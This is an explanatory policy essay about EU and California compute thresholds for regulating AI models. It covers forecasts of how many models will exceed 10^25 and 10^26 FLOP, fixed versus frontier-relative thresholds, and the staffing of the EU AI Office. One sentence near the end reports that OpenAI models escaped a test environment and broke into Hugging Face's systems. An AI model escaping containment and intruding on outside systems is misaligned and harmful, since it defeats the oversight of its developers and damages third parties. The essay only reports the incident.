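GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's estimated compute, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which put them below the 10^26 threshold. The largest runs still grew, but they did not always produce the best models. This is a problem for a projection that assumes the compute of other models will be distributed below the largest run much as it was in the past.

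Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, after which further growth would require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

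OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it held the record on Epoch AI's combined capability index until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November. These scores can't confirm the prediction about compute, since a better model can come from a smaller training run, as GPT-5 did.

The growth of post-training also complicates the measurement. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning compute separately from the main training total. Leaving out post-training hardly affected whether a model exceeded a threshold when it used 1% as much compute as pre-training, but it halves the total if the two use equal amounts. Developers may also use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI notes that it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

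### What the hardware allows

Computing capacity has continued to grow quickly, though more slowly than the largest training run was projected to grow. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Leading developers have expanded faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 103,000 H100s in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. Its capacity therefore grew 3.7x and then 4.4x, close to the 4.6x that Epoch AI assumed for the largest run.

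A developer's compute can grow faster than the global supply only if the developer takes a larger share of that supply. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so top developers have room to keep increasing their share. If they are using a much larger share within a few years, growth in their compute will depend more closely on total chip production.

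The largest data centers are also big enough for the projected runs. According to Epoch AI's September summary, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Running at 40% utilisation for 100 days, it would perform about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly five times the estimate for Grok 4. The site cost about $35 billion. If two-thirds of that went on computing equipment, Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for AI campuses, the hardware cost about $23 billion. In the median scenario, the largest cluster would have cost between $12 billion and $19 billion by September 2026, depending on which of the scenario's two growth rates applies.

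The money and chips for larger runs were therefore available, but a site's computing capacity does not all go to one training run. Epoch AI compared spending at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used a minority of research and development compute at each. OpenAI's spending on this compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, the year it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Much of the increase could have gone to experiments without adding any models to the count.

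*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI posts, projects that no data center will have meaningfully more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. This would limit the size of the largest training run at a single site, but not the number of runs above 10^26 FLOP.

A 10^26 FLOP training run is now a small expense for the leading companies. It needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days, less than 2% of OpenAI's estimated capacity in 2025. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, it would cost about $100 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the run would take about 1% of that. Companies can still choose smaller runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. But because the threshold is so cheap to reach, the count of three is probably well below the true number of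 models above 10^26 FLOP, and missing disclosure probably accounts for much of the gap.

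## What do rising counts mean for rules based on compute?

Epoch AI concludes that regulators need either more capacity or a threshold that moves. Kumar and Manning reach a similar conclusion. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. They suggest that governments could expand their capacity and lighten the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models from the rules.

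### Fixed and frontier-relative thresholds

A threshold can also rise automatically. Kumar and Manning studied frontier-relative thresholds, which equal a fixed fraction of the largest training run so far. In their example, a regulator records the training compute of the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period, and the rule applies to every new model in that period with at least a tenth as much. The threshold could rise during a long training run but not fall, so a change would never bring a model under the rule unexpectedly.

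The table gives the forecast's median number of new models each year. For the fixed thresholds, each figure is the difference between that year's cumulative median and the previous year's.

| New models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

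The frontier-relative count stays near 15 because Kumar and Manning assume that large and small models will keep roughly the shares of training compute they had from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within an order of magnitude of the largest. They also assume that the largest model will use between about 5% and 50% of each year's total, with values around 16% in the middle of the range. If total compute grows tenfold, the largest model and those just below it also grow tenfold, so about the same number of models share the larger total.

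In the central case, the number of models within a factor of 10 of the largest is about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) divided by the largest model's share of the total. A share of 16% gives 14 models, 5% gives 46 and 50% gives about five. The median is therefore stable because of the assumption that the leading developer's share won't change much. The 90% intervals are wide, at 6 to 35 models a year. In Kumar and Manning's historical data, the number varied between 7 and 19 from 2020 to 2023. In Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030, it ranges from 3 to 56, depending on how concentrated compute becomes.

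A frontier-relative threshold doesn't necessarily keep the number of regulated models small either. If a developer's duties last as long as it offers a model, about 60 models would come under the rule between 2025 and 2028. To prevent this build-up, the regulator would have to exempt older models once their training compute was less than a tenth of the largest run's.

The regulator would also need to know how much compute the largest run used, whereas with a fixed threshold a developer needs to know only its own compute. Based on Grok 4, the largest known run, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of California's. If another company had secretly trained a model with ten times as much compute, the correct threshold would be 5 × 10^26, and Grok 4 would only just reach it.

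### What better algorithms do to a threshold

Kumar and Manning point out that the choice also depends on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute amount of training compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a larger one, but a frontier-relative rule might stop covering it, or might never cover a later model with the same ability. A relative rule makes more sense if the main concern is new capabilities that nobody has studied or prepared for.

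The EU's compute threshold is a fixed number, 10^25 FLOP, but its aim is relative. The European Commission says it may update the threshold so that it continues to identify the most advanced models. This suggests that a model that was among the most advanced in 2023 could later fall below the threshold.

Progress in algorithms complicates both kinds of threshold, because developers learn to get more from the same compute. In May 2025, Epoch AI reported that existing estimates of this progress ranged from 1.8x to 5.3x a year. At 3x a year, developers could use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would have required 9 × 10^25 FLOP two years earlier. The table shows the two-year effect at each rate.

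| Annual progress | Earlier compute that 10^25 FLOP now matches | Compute now needed to match an earlier 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 3x | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 5.3x | 2.8 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^23 |

Models just above a fixed threshold thus become more capable than the ones lawmakers had in mind. Developers can also match the capability of those earlier models with less compute, so the rule doesn't cover the new models. To keep covering the same level of capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold each year. If it fell by a factor of 3 each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. More than 300 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP already in May 2025, so a regulator that kept lowering the threshold this way could soon have hundreds of models to oversee.

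A frontier-relative threshold, by contrast, rises with the largest training run. If that run's compute grows 4.6x a year, the threshold rises 21-fold in two years. If algorithmic progress adds another 3x a year, a model just below the new threshold would match an earlier model trained with about 190 times the original threshold's compute. These figures are rough, since the compute needed for a particular dangerous capability may not fall at the same rate as the compute needed for average performance. Even so, a regulator can hold either the number of covered models or their minimum capability roughly constant, but probably not both.

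### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually accept that the thresholds are imprecise. According to Kumar and Manning's summary, Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that a threshold works as an initial filter to identify general-purpose models that may be risky and need further scrutiny. Training compute is linked to capability and is easier to measure than other inputs to AI development. A regulator can use it to choose which models to examine, then assess what those models can do.

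CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticises the EU's use of these thresholds. The AI Act originally defined AI systems in a technologically neutral way and regulated them according to how they were used. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models after products such as ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. CERRE regards a threshold based on compute alone as a significant departure from the original approach, and recommends changes to make the framework more technologically neutral. GPT-5 illustrates the practical problem with relying only on compute, since OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than the weaker GPT-4.5.

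This criticism applies most strongly where compute alone settles a model's status. In the EU, compute creates a presumption about that status, which the provider can contest. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can include arguments against the classification. The Commission's guidelines require those arguments to rest on the model's capabilities, according to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, on grounds that include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. California's definition of a frontier model, by contrast, considers compute and how general the model is, but not how dangerous it is.

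Of the EU's two corrections, adding dangerous models below the threshold is harder than exempting harmless ones above it. Providers have a reason to come forward and argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, but no such reason to report a dangerous model below it, so the Commission has to find those models itself. As algorithms improve, a growing number of capable models will fall below the threshold, and the rules will depend more on the Commission's monitoring.

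### Models, companies and caseloads

A forecast of how many models will exceed a threshold doesn't directly show how much work a regulator will have. Kumar and Manning warn that their counts may be higher than the number of models EU law covers. The EU AI Act does not apply to a model that a company offers only in China, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose AI. The Act also excludes models that companies train and use only for internal research, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains.

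Modified models could raise the number. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the rule should add few models for now. It could add more if companies start spending heavily on retraining open models.

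The amount of work also varies between models. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can follow to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter (in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) describes a full assessment before each model's release. The provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, but it doesn't have to redo earlier work that still applies.

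*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a company releasing Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, the two smaller models need very little separate work. Epoch AI could then count three models when the regulator has roughly one full assessment to review.

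For some duties, the number of companies matters more than the number of models. A provider that signs the Code adopts a safety framework for the models it is developing or selling, and the people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. California's heaviest duties likewise fall on large developers. The three models known to exceed 10^26 FLOP come from two companies, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI did not forecast the number of developers, though it recommended doing so as a next step, so the 235 models in its median scenario for 2030 could belong to a dozen companies or a hundred.

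An official list would at least show how many models the EU rules cover. Article 52(6), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### The EU's review of its threshold

Pressure to change the 10^25 threshold began before the Commission could enforce the rules. When the final Code came out on 10 July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs of its safety chapter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wrote that the threshold had covered a handful of models when the Act passed but might soon cover many that were no longer among the most advanced. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on capabilities or other factors. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews,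 risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarises their request as a call for a higher compute threshold, and the FAR.AI talk reports that the chairs had publicly suggested 10^26.

Kumar and Manning's median projection is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, about as many as the 77 they project above 10^25 at the end of 2026. Raising the threshold tenfold once would therefore delay the growth in the number of models above it by about two years. The Commission would have to raise the threshold about 21-fold every two years to keep it at the same fraction of the largest training run, if that run's compute grows 4.6x a year.

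Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP could also have excluded leading models. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Of these, Epoch AI had an estimate above that level only for Claude Opus 4, and that estimate was uncertain. AI Frontiers reported in the same month that the existing threshold covered every frontier model. A higher threshold would have covered fewer models, but regulation would have relied more on the Commission to designate the ones it missed.

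*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 30 July that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold for a different reason, to reduce the burden on their own companies. Bengio and other experts supported a revision combined with a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a type of secondary law that it adopts itself. It planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

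In February 2026 an internal Commission document set out the year's priorities for carrying out the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among them. The Commission moved the criteria for designating models with systemic risk down the list, among other items, as Bertuzzi (2026) also reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. If the Commission follows that order, it will adjust the threshold before it develops the alternatives to compute that the chairs had asked for.

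Two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, and tens of models could pass the threshold in the coming months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published a delegated act changing the threshold, or a draft of one. The EU has so far relied on the regulator's capacity, one of the two responses that Epoch AI described.

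### Enforcement capacity

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that its AI Office can now:

- request information, and access to a model for testing;
- require measures to reduce risks;
- impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover;
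- ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and to use these powers where discussion is not enough. It had already held such discussions during the previous year.

The team that evaluates the most advanced models is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36 people just before enforcement began. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a slightly higher figure of over 40 in the safety unit, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office, in a parliamentary reply quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

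Whether 36 people are enough depends heavily on what they have to supervise. If they were responsible for all 77 models in Kumar and Manning's median projection for the end of 2026, each person would have about two. If there were 5 to 15 providers, two to seven people would supervise each company, some of which employ thousands. The Code's chairs wanted 100 people in the safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI.

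Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission's safety unit and its unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people in total, and that the Commission expects about 40 more positions during 2027. If it fills them all, the two units will grow by 56%. Kumar and Manning's median projection for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises by 52% in the same year, so staffing would roughly keep pace with the count, though from a low base. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

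Some of the AI Office's work has little to do with the number of models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. One company with several serious incidents may take up more staff time than many companies with uneventful releases. The threshold also doesn't settle every question of scope. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was unclear how far the Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before release, according to a New York Times investigation cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

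The AI Office also has to check what companies tell it. In November, three civil society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including figures for compute use. Outside estimates based on benchmark scores are too imprecise to show whether a model close to 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold. The AI Office can demand the developer's records, but it needs enough technical staff to tell whether they are accurate.
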